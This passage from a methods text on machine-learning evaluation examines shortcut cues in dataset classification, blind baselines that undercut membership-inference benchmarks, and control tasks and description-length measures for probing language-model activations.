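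The textures are much better evidence. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the trained networks on artificial patterns, without objects or scenes, at two sizes. At 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned about three quarters or more of the patterns to DataComp. At 640 by 640, that share fell to about a quarter, and CC became the most common answer, with 493 to 571 of the 1,000 patterns. Since there were no objects to explain the change, the networks evidently use traces of size. How much they use these traces on real photographs is less clear, because a network that normally relies on content may fall back on a weaker cue when there is no content to recognize.

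Two-step resizing shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, so that all pictures went through the same final enlargement. Accuracy dropped by 13 to 18 points, but the shrinking also removed three quarters of each picture's pixels, and some real detail with them. Liu and He's network lost only about 6 points when they reduced pictures to 64 by 64, although it had a hundred times as many training pictures from which to learn other cues.

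To make the residuals, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted the original, leaving only the detail that resizing destroys. Networks trained on these residuals alone did better than networks trained on the pictures themselves. They conclude that resizing introduces a fingerprint for each dataset. That is probably right, since a picture that was originally smaller than 224 pixels should lose almost nothing and leave a nearly blank residual. But the detail lost from a large picture includes the sharp edges of objects, so its residual also shows their outlines, and the experiment doesn't isolate size as cleanly as the textures do.

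Saleknia and Sabokrou's own evidence contradicts one of their arguments. They suggest that Liu and He's accuracy rose with more training pictures because more pictures give a better estimate of each collection's range of sizes. But their plots show that 2,000 pictures already match CC's full range almost perfectly, while Liu and He's accuracy kept rising up to a million pictures per collection. The extra pictures may have helped the network detect size from subtle traces or learn about content, but they can't have added much information about how common each size is.

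### Clustering without the labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou measure content without training on collection labels. They pass each picture through DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. They compress the features to 20 numbers per picture and use the k-means algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups by similarity. They then match the groups to the collections in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

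The procedure recovered the three collections with 46.95% accuracy. It recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.80% accuracy and 37 breeds of cats and dogs with 84.08%. A larger version of DINOv2 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 96.43% but not on the three collections, where it was 45.99%. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ far less in content than supervised classifiers suggest.

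Clustering can fail to separate two collections even when their contents differ completely, because it finds the largest differences among the pictures, which need not be the ones between collections. Suppose collection A contains cats and cars, and collection B contains dogs and trucks, all in equal numbers. Two clusters would probably be animals and vehicles. Each would be half from A and half from B, so the clustering accuracy would be 50%.

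The difference would show up with four clusters, and Saleknia and Sabokrou tried two to ten. The normalized mutual information between the clusters and the collections, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 9.0 with two clusters and between 6.3 and 7.4 with three or more. These low scores rule out a few big themes that each belong to one collection. But ten clusters are still very few for web pictures, which show thousands of kinds of things.

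Their own data show how much clustering can miss. A linear classifier trained on the same kind of DINOv2 features identified the right collection 66.91% of the time, 20 points more than clustering. In another test, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that sharpens detail, then used each method to tell the originals from the enlarged copies. The linear classifier was right 76.61% of the time and clustering 50.01%, which is chance. They count this in favour of clustering, because the copies differ from the originals only in resolution. But it also shows that clustering can entirely miss a difference that a linear classifier detects fairly well from the same features. Nothing in the method guarantees that it misses only incidental differences.

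The 66.91% doesn't measure content alone either, because the enlargement test shows that DINOv2 features carry traces of resolution. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found such traces in many of the 47 networks they examined. They processed pictures with randomly chosen settings, froze each network, and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the network's features. With features from the best networks trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, the classifier was over 80% accurate at picking the JPEG compression level from six options. Networks trained without labels or text, a group that includes DINOv2, generally carried the weakest traces. DINOv2 was therefore a sensible choice, but we don't know how much of the 66.91% comes from content.

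Saleknia and Sabokrou also looked at what the correctly clustered pictures show. Those from CC mostly showed people, clothing or indoor scenes, those from DataComp product shots and graphics, and those from YFCC nature, streets and vehicles. When they had CLIP sort the pictures into these themes, it put 84% to 86% of those from each collection in the expected theme. These high figures reflect the clustering more than the collections, because clustering puts similar pictures together, so the correctly clustered pictures from any collection are bound to share a theme.

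### Outlines, captions and average colour

Zeng and colleagues kept one kind of information in the pictures, removed the rest, and trained a new classifier on the result. With their shorter training schedule, the network scored 82.0% on the original pictures.

| What the classifier received | Held-out accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
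| Pictures reconstructed by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Maps showing what kind of thing each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The maps, captions and boxes are meant to keep content and discard most traces of processing. A trained network made the maps by assigning each pixel to one of 150 categories, such as wall or sky. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, wrote the captions. The autoencoder encodes each picture in fewer numbers and rebuilds it, which should remove some traces of compression. Zeng and colleagues take the small drop to 77.4% as a sign that such traces matter less than content. But an autoencoder rebuilds a blurred picture as a blurred picture, so traces of the original size could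 easily survive.

Captions can carry incidental cues too. LLaVA encodes pictures with a version of CLIP, whose features retain strong traces of image processing. LLaVA's captions may describe a small picture as "blurry" or omit objects too small to make out. A researcher could measure this by captioning each picture at full size and again after shrinking it, then training a classifier to tell the two sets of captions apart. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the networks they used to extract content have their own biases.

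Still, hints of this kind probably don't account for most of the 30 points by which captions beat chance. A simpler classifier shows more clearly how the datasets differ in content. Zeng and colleagues recorded only which objects appeared in each picture and fitted a logistic regression, whose weights are easy to interpret. It was right about 52% of the time. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles pointed to YFCC, while rings, vases and websites pointed to CC or DataComp. We'd expect such differences between a site for personal photographs and the general web.

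Both sides are partly right. The collections differ enough in content that captions identify the source almost twice as often as chance, and networks trained on the pictures do use traces of size. But Zeng and colleagues rely too heavily on the accuracy from content as a guide to what the original classifier used, and Saleknia and Sabokrou rely too heavily on a low clustering score as a measure of how much the content differs.

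We also cannot divide the 82% into shares for each cue, because the cues overlap. Boxes, which give the names and positions of objects, scored 61.5% alone. Outlines alone scored 73.1%, and adding boxes did not change that score. Randomly rearranged pixels, which keep the colours, scored 52.2% alone and 68.9% with boxes.

### Cues that suffice, cues in use and cues a model needs

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. A cue is sufficient if a model given only that cue scores well. A trained model uses a cue if changing the cue in new inputs changes the model's answers. A cue is necessary if accuracy falls when researchers remove it and train again.

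The pictures that Shah and colleagues made by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph give different answers to these questions.

| Cue | Does it suffice? | Do the trained networks use it? | Do they need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (0 or 1) | Yes, 100% | Yes, shuffling the digits cuts accuracy to chance | Hardly, the photographs alone give 95.4% |
| Photograph (car or truck) | Yes, 95.4% | No, shuffling the photographs changes nothing | No, the digits alone give 100% |

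The original networks used only the digits and ignored the cars and trucks. A network retrained on the photographs alone still reaches 95.4%, less than 5 points below the original accuracy. A researcher who saw this might wrongly conclude that the original networks recognized cars and trucks, or that the digits hardly mattered to them. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. A network trained with all the cues used only the simple one, but networks trained on such data without the simple cue still reached 100%.

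All the accuracies in Zeng and colleagues' table measure how well a given kind of information is enough to tell the collections apart, not whether the original classifier used it. As evidence that the classifier used objects, they offer heat maps of the image regions that most affected its answers. These regions often contained objects such as a herd of elephants or a pen. They also found that the classifier did better on kinds of object that come mostly from one collection. This suggests that it used objects, but a heat map that highlights an elephant doesn't show whether the network responded to the animal or to the sharpness of its outline. Saleknia and Sabokrou's textures show that their networks used traces of image size, and two-step resizing comes closest to testing whether the networks needed those traces.

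The same confusion affected a well-known claim about ImageNet classifiers. Geirhos and other researchers gave networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks mostly classified these pictures by texture, which led many people to conclude that they rely on it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may follow the more conspicuous cue when two conflict and still do well without it. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

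Training matters here as well as design: a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. None of these networks was trained on shuffled pictures. When Zeng and colleagues trained their networks on pictures cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled, the networks named the collection almost as well as before. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a large drop on altered test pictures need not mean that a network retrained on such pictures would do badly.

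### Four ways to test for a shortcut

A researcher who suspects a shortcut can remove it and train the model again. If accuracy falls to chance, the model relied on that shortcut and had no substitute. If accuracy stays high, the model may be using another shortcut, a problem Saleknia and Sabokrou compare to Whac-A-Mole. Removing a shortcut can also remove useful information, as shrinking pictures does.

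She can also keep only the suspected cue. The 48.5% from average colour is the minimum a classifier could gain from colour. If the score were at chance, she could rule out the cue working alone, though it might still matter in combination with something else.

Matching the classes on the cue avoids altering the examples. In the imaginary collections A and B, she would pick equal numbers of large and small pictures from each. Size would then no longer help to tell the collections apart, and the best accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%, the accuracy possible from the scenes alone. For the real collections, she could train again using only pictures that were originally between, say, 450 and 550 pixels across. Saleknia and Sabokrou do not report this experiment, which would have tested their explanation more directly than two-step resizing did. However, pictures of one size may not be typical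 of their collection, and matching on size leaves any differences in compression and any unsuspected cues in place.

Testing on data from another source can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, as with the pneumonia detector. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since a real sign of disease may also look different on another hospital's machines. This control isn't available for dataset classification, because the source is the label.

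### Withholding the supposed cause

A researcher who suspects that the information in a score comes from a specific source can remove that source and see whether a classifier does just as well without it. The clearest examples come from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. People use it, for example, to detect the use of copyrighted books or to check whether test questions leaked into training.

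A typical method, called an attack, computes a score from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the words of a text. To evaluate it, researchers collect texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"), and measure how well the score separates them. They take good separation as a sign that the model has retained something about its training texts. But companies often keep their training data secret, so researchers had to assemble the two sets afterwards, and the sets differed in ways other than membership.

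Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such benchmarks with classifiers that had no access to the model under attack. Some of these blind classifiers used dates in the text. Others used word counts, or short sequences of words or characters that were much more common among members. The researchers chose the words and sequences using one part of the data and tested them on the rest.

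The results use two measures. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. The other measure is the share of members detected at a threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of non-members. If that share is 1%, guessing would detect 1% of members too.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
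| WikiMIA | Detected at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Detected at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Detected at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Detected at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Detected at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

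WikiMIA's members are easy to tell from its non-members because the two groups cover different periods. The members are Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and the non-members are pages on events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 detected 52.3% of the members at a 5% false alarm rate, more than the best attack did. Counting words detected 94.7% at the same rate.

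Other benchmarks failed even though their makers had tried to remove such differences. For the Project Gutenberg benchmark, the makers chose old books published in the same period, but took the non-members from books added to the website later. By then the site had changed the preface it attaches to each book, for instance by ending a link in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even with the preface removed, a blind classifier detected 16.6% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. In LAION-MI, a set of captioned pictures, the non-members' captions had gone through a translation program. The members' original captions occasionally contained Russian letters and unusual spaces, which the program rarely or never produced.

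In three of the eight benchmarks, the blind classifier scored less than a point higher than the attack, which is effectively a draw. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the blind classifiers that counted words learned from labelled members and non-members, while many attacks use no labelled examples. But the criticism holds even if the blind classifiers are no better than the attacks. If a classifier with no access to the language model can score 79.9%, an attack's score of 79.6% is no evidence that the attack extracted anything from the model. It may still have extracted some real information, but we can't tell from these benchmarks.

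Newer benchmarks have often repeated the mistake. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied the same idea to several recent text and image benchmarks and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It found LAION-MI mostly unaffected. This is compatible with the difference Das and colleagues found there, because rare characters identify only a small share of the members, and *FiMMIA* used AUC, which averages over all examples.

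One remedy is to match members and non-members and then check the result with a blind classifier. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that shared too many 13-token sequences with it. They then searched for members with nearly the same word frequencies as the remaining non-members and, where possible, the same dates and quality. A blind classifier based on word counts had an average AUC of 0.50, and its AUC for each of nine kinds of text was between 0.48 and 0.52.

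On the matched texts, the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of the oldest and simplest of them compares the probability that the language model assigns to a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. The remaining signal most likely comes from the language model, since the blind classifier was at chance. But the blind classifier ignored word order, and some kinds of text had little more than a hundred members, so it could have missed a subtle difference in the texts themselves.

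Shi and colleagues also made a version with members picked at random instead of matched, and AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for an attack based on the language model's probabilities alone, but fell by 0.31 for the one that also uses file compression. Incidental differences can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

Das and colleagues recommend the more reliable remedy of using language models whose developers split the data at random before training. Membership is then independent of the text, so by the proof given earlier no blind classifier can be expected to beat chance. The Pile, a public collection of text, comes with an official test set. The makers of DataComp and a similar collection of text drew random subsets of much larger pools and trained models on them. Most of those models were trained only on the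 part of the subset that passed a quality filter, so a researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members. Otherwise a blind classifier could tell members from non-members by quality.

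## Random labels when probing a model's activations

In membership inference, researchers had to work out whether a score came from the language model or from the texts themselves, and probing raises a similar question. A probe may score well mainly because the model's activations already encode the property being tested, or mainly because the probe itself learned to predict the labels. Random labels can help distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers assign them in the right way.

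### What held-out accuracy means for a probe

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list at every layer. Nobody can tell what the numbers represent just by looking at them. To find out whether they record a word's part of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the model without changing it and collects each word's activations from one layer. She then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the part of speech from the activations and tests it on new sentences. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken good scores as a sign of the information's quality, readability or usability, often without defining these terms.

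It is hardly surprising when a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's activations with accuracy above chance. People can work out parts of speech from the sentence, so the sentence must contain that information, and so must any activations from which the sentence could be recovered. Accuracy above chance was a discovery for the image collections because nobody knew in advance how much their classes differed.

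Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) turn this into a proof in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Here I(T; S) is the mutual information between the tags T and the sentence S, and R is the activations for the whole sentence. The model computes R from S, and processing S cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, R also determines S, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) and the two are equal. The proof does not depend on what the model has learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produce different activations.

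A high score therefore shows only that a classifier can learn the property from the activations. Researchers usually want to know whether the model represents the property in a simple form and whether the model uses the property.

### One random tag for each word

In the control task of Hewitt and Liang, random labels belong to words instead of individual examples. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows.

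1. List every distinct word in the text. ("The" may occur thousands of times, but it is one distinct word.)
2. Draw a random tag for each distinct word from the 45 tags of the real task, choosing common tags more often.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in every sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
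5. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For example, take two sentences that contain five distinct words between them.

| Word | Real tag in "the dogs run" | Real tag in "the long run ended" | Random tag in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | | determiner |
| run | verb | noun | adjective |
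| long | | adjective | verb |
| ended | | verb | noun |

"Run" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but its random tag is "adjective" in both. Suppose these are the training sentences and "the dogs ended" is a test sentence. A probe can get all three random tags right if it can identify each word from the activations and has learned that word's tag. The language model cannot have stored the tags, because the researcher drew them at random after training it. If the test sentence is "the cats ended", the probe can only guess the tag for "cats", which is not in the training sentences. The highest accuracy to expect is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

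These random labels are assigned by group, like the arbitrary block labels in the EEG experiments. A high score in those experiments was a warning that the classifier could recognize the recording block. In probing, researchers expect the same words to occur in training and testing, and the score measures how well a probe can learn an arbitrary rule about them.

### Large and small probes

A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer predicted real tags from ELMo's activations with almost the same accuracy, but their accuracy on random tags was very different. Hewitt and Liang then tried to make both kinds of probe more selective.

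| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

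Accuracy on real tags stays within half a point throughout the table, while accuracy on random tags varies by almost 30 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 points on random tags, so predicting the real tags evidently takes very little of the large probe's capacity. Adding a second hidden layer makes little difference to either score.

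Dropout was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it made probes with hidden layers slightly less selective on this task. In image networks, it had hindered the memorization of noise. The results possibly differ because a word keeps the same random tag every time it occurs, so the tag is a pattern that holds across many examples.

Penalizing large weights made probes more selective, but only at well-chosen strengths. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the 39,832 sentences also made them more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random-label task. But part of the effect must be automatic, because with fewer training sentences more of the test words are new, and no probe can predict a new word's random tag.

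In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dogs run", for example, "the" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "run". The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on grammar and 82.4% on the random rules. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7.

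Selectivity may be negative simply because the random rules are easier to learn than the grammar task. The probe has to remember only one of three rules for each word, while grammar depends on the whole sentence. Selectivity therefore can't be compared across different tasks. Hewitt and Liang accept that a probe with a hidden layer may still be the better choice for grammar, because the simplest probe misses some of the information.

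### Shuffled examples answer another question

Some recent studies train probes on random labels that are not tied to anything that recurs. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and five documents. The documents answered the question, did not answer it, or contradicted each other. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could tell the three cases apart with 69% to 91% accuracy, depending on the language model. When they shuffled the training labels, average accuracy fell to 33.2%. They conclude that the real score depends on meaningful labels and not just on the probe's ability to separate arbitrary classes.

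But the proof given earlier shows that after such a shuffle, any probe's expected score on independent test data is one third, whether it memorized every shuffled label or could memorize none. The result therefore doesn't measure the probe's capacity. It is still a useful check of the pipeline, since a score well above one third would have pointed to leakage.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained linear probes on a vision-language model's activations to predict the correct answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. Citing Hewitt and Liang, they gave each question its own random answer letter and wrote that above-chance accuracy on these letters would come from the probe's capacity. This misunderstands what the control measures. Each probe had 2,048 activations per question as inputs and trained on about 153 questions, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can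 normally fit any labels on so few examples. The probes therefore had enough capacity to memorize the entire training set, yet they would still score near chance on held-out questions with random letters.

The random letters also set the wrong baseline. Zhang and colleagues drew the four letters with equal probability, so guessing scores 25%. In the real data, A was correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so a probe that always answered A would score 37%. Selectivity therefore includes about 12 points that a probe could gain without using the activations. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing random tags at the same frequencies as the real tags.

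Neither study reports accuracy on the shuffled training labels, which would have measured capacity, as it did in the experiments with image networks. The confusion is understandable, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends control tasks for every probing study but defines them only as assigning random labels to inputs. It leaves out the requirement that occurrences of the same word share a label. Belinkov also points out that it is less clear how to design a control task for a property of whole sentences. Unlike words, most sentences and questions occur only once, so there is no obvious group to share a label.

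Huq and colleagues also ran a more informative control, a classifier that used only the words of the question and documents, not activations. It scored 35.6%. Like the blind classifiers for membership inference, this control tests whether the answer can be predicted from the inputs alone. In this case, word choice was evidently not enough to predict it.

### Random labels for each position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a group of activations that does recur. They had two language models reason through questions step by step and saved the activations at each position of the reasoning. They then inserted these activations, one position at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Only some insertions led to the right answer, and a linear probe learned to predict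 from the activations which ones would.

The probe could have done this without detecting anything about the reasoning, because inserting activations from early positions succeeds more often than inserting those from late ones. Suppose insertion succeeds for 3 of 4 early activations and 1 of 4 late ones. A probe that detects only whether an activation is early or late would then have an AUC of 0.75, meaning it ranks a random success above a random failure 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

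Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. In the first, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. In the example, 3 of the 4 early labels would still be "success", but which 3 would be random. A probe that relied on position would keep its AUC of about 0.75, and a probe that recognized the individual successes would fall to that level. In the second, they gave each position a single random label, shared by all questions. This is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of words.

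| Labels | Average AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | Average AUC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The first control shows that position explains little of the real score. The second shows that a linear probe cannot easily learn an arbitrary label for each position. Shuffling all the labels together would have given about 0.50 and tested neither of these points. The controls also revealed a failure that is not visible in the averages. On one of the 25 tasks, which asks about causes, Qwen's real probe had an AUC of 0.52, slightly lower than that of the probe trained on random position labels.

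### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between tags and activations. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a tag before seeing the activations, and let L be the probe's average cost in bits, calculated as for usable information. Then, on average,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − L.

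Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, apart from sampling error, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. A researcher who deliberately uses a weaker probe will underestimate that information.

They also object to the control task itself. It removes ambiguity, since a word like "love" must always have the same random tag, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is therefore a lookup table that returns each known word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. If 5% of test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the table mislabels 0.05 × 0.87, or about 4%, of test words. Choosing probes for high selectivity favors those that are bad at memorizing, although people also have to memorize a great deal to learn a language.

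Pimentel and colleagues are right to argue for using the best probe if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But they also prove that the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, so we would learn nothing about the model from a perfect probe. They accept this consequence and suggest that future work should define how easy the information is to extract, which is close to what researchers who prefer simple probes already wanted to measure.

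Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. In eleven languages, they compared activations from BERT with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's activations determine both the word and its context, so in theory they contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, even though the researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The information must have been in BERT's activations, but the probes could not learn to extract all of it from the available training data.

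Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns. They write a probe's cost as

L = H(T) − I(T; R) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The cost can be low because the activations contain much information or because the probe has learned to use it well.

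Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to the kind of comparison Pimentel and colleagues made with fastText, and Belinkov's review repeats this claim. It is doubtful for two reasons. First, the derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's task the activations reveal the word, and the word determines its label. Second, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because selectivity measured by accuracy correlated no better with selectivity measured by loss, but a researcher who ranked probes by one criterion would still learn very little about their ranking by the other.

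### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, a sender has both the activations and the labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. The easier the labels are to learn from the activations, the shorter the message can be.

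In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. It sends the first block uncompressed, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train identical probes on that block. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block, so a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until the receiver has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

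Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two equally common classes. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe has by then learned to give each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If a second probe learns more slowly, giving the correct labels a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 examples and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is 100 + 295 + 76, or about 471 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second one's labels take about twice as many bits because it needs more examples to learn them.

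Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
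| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 1, accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but describing the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags (negative selectivity), because a lookup table can solve the random task completely but cannot distinguish "run" as a noun from "run" as a verb. The real tags still have a shorter description, so the activations must make them easier to learn.

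In another version of the method, the sender also transmits the probe's weights, so more complicated probes add more to the description length. This version gave similar results, and Voita and Titov report that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings while accuracy did not. Their method replaces Hewitt and Liang's search for a suitable probe size or amount of training data with a single measure that accounts for both. The result still depends on the type of probe and how the researcher trains it, so, like usable information, it describes the activations only relative to a particular kind of probe.

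Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in layer 1, so probes on that layer may rely more on word identity. Description length supports this explanation, since random tags take more bits to encode at layer 2. But the real tags also take fewer bits at layer 1, which suggests that parts of speech are easier to extract there. Higher selectivity at layer 2 is therefore not evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

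### Probing an untrained network

The comparison of layers shows that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed this more directly by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. It also tested a method without a separate probe, which trained a set of extra input vectors, called a prefix, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

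| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Randomizing GPT-2's weights cut the larger probe's accuracy on random tags from 69.6% to 45.7%, although the probe's design had not changed. To learn a word's random tag, a probe must identify the word, which is evidently easier to do from trained activations. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

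Probing an untrained copy of the model is a separate control that estimates how much of a probe's score comes from training the model. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, which a probe can learn from. On untrained GPT-2, the two probes were nearly as accurate on random tags as on real ones. In both cases, they were probably identifying words as well as they could and using the tags memorized for them. Training GPT-2 raised accuracy on real tags by 51 points for the linear probe and 46 for the other.

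The result depends on how much of the network the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that combine them into a representation of context. A linear probe on it scored 96.3% on real part-of-speech tags, 0.3 points below layer 2 of the trained network. Word vectors alone are enough for most parts of speech, so this small gap doesn't show that training the other layers added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained version and 31.4 for layer 2, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognizing words. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work in which the trained network clearly did better when probes had fewer training examples.

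The two controls can lead to opposite conclusions. The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, but it ranks best on the untrained-network control because its accuracy there is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues take this low accuracy as a sign that the prefix learns little by itself. But a prefix acts through every layer of the network, and they acknowledge that random layers may simply prevent it from learning. A low score on an untrained network can therefore mean either that the method extracts only what the model learned in training or that it cannot work with random activations.

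### What a selective probe has found

High selectivity supports the conclusion that the real labels fit the activations better than arbitrary labels for the same words do. If a linear probe can learn only 71% of random tags but 97% of real ones, ELMo must place words with the same part of speech in similar regions, so the probe doesn't have to learn each word separately.

This regularity could be something other than grammar, such as spelling. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, and many English adverbs end in "-ly". A probe that used spelling would do well on real tags and badly on random ones, because the random tags are unrelated to spelling. The probe would be selective, but it would not show that ELMo represents parts of speech as such. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same concern about word frequency, which also correlates with part of speech.

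The real task and the random-label task are separate, and a probe that can memorize random tags need not have memorized the real ones. A selectivity of 26 points therefore does not mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from the model and the other 71 from the probe. For the same reason, low selectivity does not show that the activations lack the property, only that it is unclear how much of the score the probe could have achieved by learning each word separately.

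### New data, and what the model uses

A probe can pass these controls and still do much worse on new data. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, probes passed both position controls on almost every task. But when they were tested on other tasks of the same type, their average AUC was only 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. On tasks of a different type, it was 0.65 and 0.62. Some of what the probes had learned carried over, but much of it was specific to the task they were trained on.

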